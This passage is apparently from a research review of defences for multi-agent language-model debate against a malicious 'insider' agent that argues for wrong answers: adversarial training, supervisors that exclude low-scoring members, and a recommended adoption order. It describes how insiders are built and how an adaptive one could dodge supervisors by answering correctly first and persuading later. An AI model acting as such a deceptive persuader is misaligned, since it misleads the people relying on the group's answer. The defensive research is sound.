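Ju and colleagues got a far better result by training the honest agents. They had an earlier version of their insider attack the agents on a separate set of training questions. For each reply, they looked up the same agent's answer at the same point in an insider-free debate on the same question. The agent's model then wrote at least four new replies to the attacked conversation. Ju and colleagues labelled a new reply "consistent" if it gave the answer from the insider-free debate and "swayed" if it didn't, and trained the model on 5,652 pairs to prefer the consistent one.

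With the insider present, the trained agents answered 68.8% of the test questions correctly, compared with 25.4% for untrained agents. With no insider, the trained agents' accuracy was 71.3%, slightly higher than the 68.9% before training. Training also raised accuracy against P-RL, the strongest of the earlier persuaders, from 42.8% to 68.1%. The agents had not trained against P-RL, so they must have learned more than how to recognise one insider's style.

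Ju and colleagues acknowledge, however, that they did not retrain the insider against any of the defences, including this one. A real insider could record debates with the hardened agents and practise on simulated copies of them, just as the original insider did with untrained agents. Similarly, FLDetector, a defence for federated learning, looked perfect on easy data until Khan and colleagues designed an attack specifically against it. The 68.8% was therefore measured against an insider trained for different opponents, and a retrained one could do more damage.

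Adversarial training also requires an operator that can fine-tune the agents. If several companies supply the models, each has to train its own, and the company behind the insider can't be relied on to do so.

### Do hardened agents still accept good corrections?

An agent can resist every insider by ignoring everyone, but then there is no reason to hold a debate. The training method carries some risk of teaching agents to do this because it never uses the correct answer. If an agent was wrong in the debate without the insider, the method labels a reply that repeats the mistake as consistent and one that gives the right answer as swayed.

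The method can also reward an agent for changing its answer, as well as for keeping it, because the comparison answer comes from the same round of an honest debate and may already include a correction. Suppose an agent first answers 225 gems, then changes to 595 after reading an honest neighbour's response. If an insider argues for 560 in the attacked version of that debate, 595 is the consistent answer, so the training rewards the agent for accepting the honest neighbour's correction.

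The 71.3% accuracy without an attack is reassuring, but it doesn't establish that the agents still listen to one another. Batra and colleagues found that debate adds little to an immediate vote for Qwen3.5-9B, the model that Ju and colleagues trained, so a group that had stopped listening might score almost as well. The damage would be easier to see in a group that depends on correction, such as the Llama agents of Nilayam and colleagues, which did much better at hard mathematics once a stronger honest model joined them. Agents that ignored the stronger model would have missed most of that gain.

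Some evidence suggests that filtering, at least, still allows corrections. With SAC, the weak models improved from 42% to 55% on the 500 mathematics problems, and the strong ones from 68% to 72%. On the five commonsense collections, the weak models stayed at 50%. Nobody had trained these agents to resist persuasion, so the result doesn't carry over to agents with that training.

Ju and colleagues did not test how their hardened agents respond to good arguments, but an operator could do so with fairly little effort. Before and after training, the operator gives a sound argument to agents that have the wrong answer and a false argument to agents that have the right one, then counts how often each group switches answers. If both rates drop to 5%, the agents have learned to resist arguments whether or not they are sound. If only the rate for false arguments drops, they have learned to tell good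 arguments from bad ones.

### Removing a bad member before the discussion

An outside supervisor can act before the insider has persuaded anyone. In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) first have every model answer alone. A supervisor that takes no part in the discussion scores these answers, and the system excludes the models with the lowest scores. The researchers tried two supervisors, an ordinary language model acting as a judge and a reward model, which is trained to rate replies.

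Their groups each had five honest models, fine-tuned on different data, and one malicious model. They tested the defences against two kinds of malicious model. They trained one with reversed rewards so that it learned to give bad answers, and altered the other's internal activity while it wrote. Both did more damage than a model that was only given hostile instructions, so a test with a prompted insider can make a group look safer than it is.

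The defences restored performance to an average of 95.31% of its level without the malicious model. This average appears to include a version with no supervisor, in which debating models vote on whom to exclude. The supervisors alone reached 96.8%. Both figures are shares of the original performance, not of the loss, so a group that the attack hardly affected would score close to 100% with no defence. The table gives the scores, out of 100, for one of the debate systems when the malicious model had altered internal activity.

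| Task | No malicious model | Undefended | Models vote | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining requests that a model should refuse | 29.8 | 20.0 | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| School mathematics | 65.3 | 65.9 | 66.4 | 66.4 |
| General knowledge | 60.7 | 54.9 | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| Programming | 87.1 | 77.9 | 84.3 | 83.6 |

In these debates, the vote did about as well as the outside judge. On three of the four tasks, the defended groups also beat the group that had no malicious model. Excluding the weakest member probably helps even when that member is honest, so some of the recovery may not come from catching the attacker. Yang and colleagues don't report how the supervisor affects an all-honest group, a comparison that would separate the two effects.

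The supervisor made more difference in routing systems, which send each question to one model. If the router picks the malicious model, no other model contributes to the answer. In one such system, the score for declining requests dropped from 61.3 to 18.4, and the reward model raised it only to 46.0, about three-quarters of the original. Across all the defended systems, recovery on this task averaged 89%.

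Scoring first answers exposes an insider only if it answers badly from the start. The insider that Ju and colleagues trained declares its wrong answer in every round, so a supervisor that could solve the question might catch it. Another insider could give the right answer at first and argue for the wrong one later. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their malicious models may not represent adaptive adversaries.

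### Where to start

None of these studies tests the measures together, so a sensible order for adopting them depends on the resources each one requires and how well it has worked against a capable attacker.

1. **Keep the first answers.** The operator should save what each agent answers before any discussion and compare a simple vote on those answers with the result of the debate. If the debate adds little accuracy on the operator's own tasks, the group can do without it. The insider then has one vote and nobody to persuade.
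2. **Check the first answers from outside.** A program can add up a list or run a piece of code, and no argument will change its result. Where no program can check the answer, a supervisor should solve the question before it reads the agents' answers. The operator should also run it on an all-honest group to see whom it excludes.
3. **Hide the least-supported reply during discussion.** This takes no extra model calls and did better than the other filters against a trained persuader. It can also hide the only agent that is right, so the supervisor should still see every first answer.
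4. **Train the honest agents against an insider.** This has by far the best result so far, but it needs access to the models and a capable insider to train against. Before relying on it, the operator should retrain the insider against the hardened agents and check that they still accept sound corrections.
5. **Add scoring by the receivers only if it passes a test.** The agents should be able to give low scores to well-argued false answers, since irrelevant ones are too easy to reject.

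Confidence that agents report for themselves should play no part in any of this, because an insider can claim whatever number it likes.
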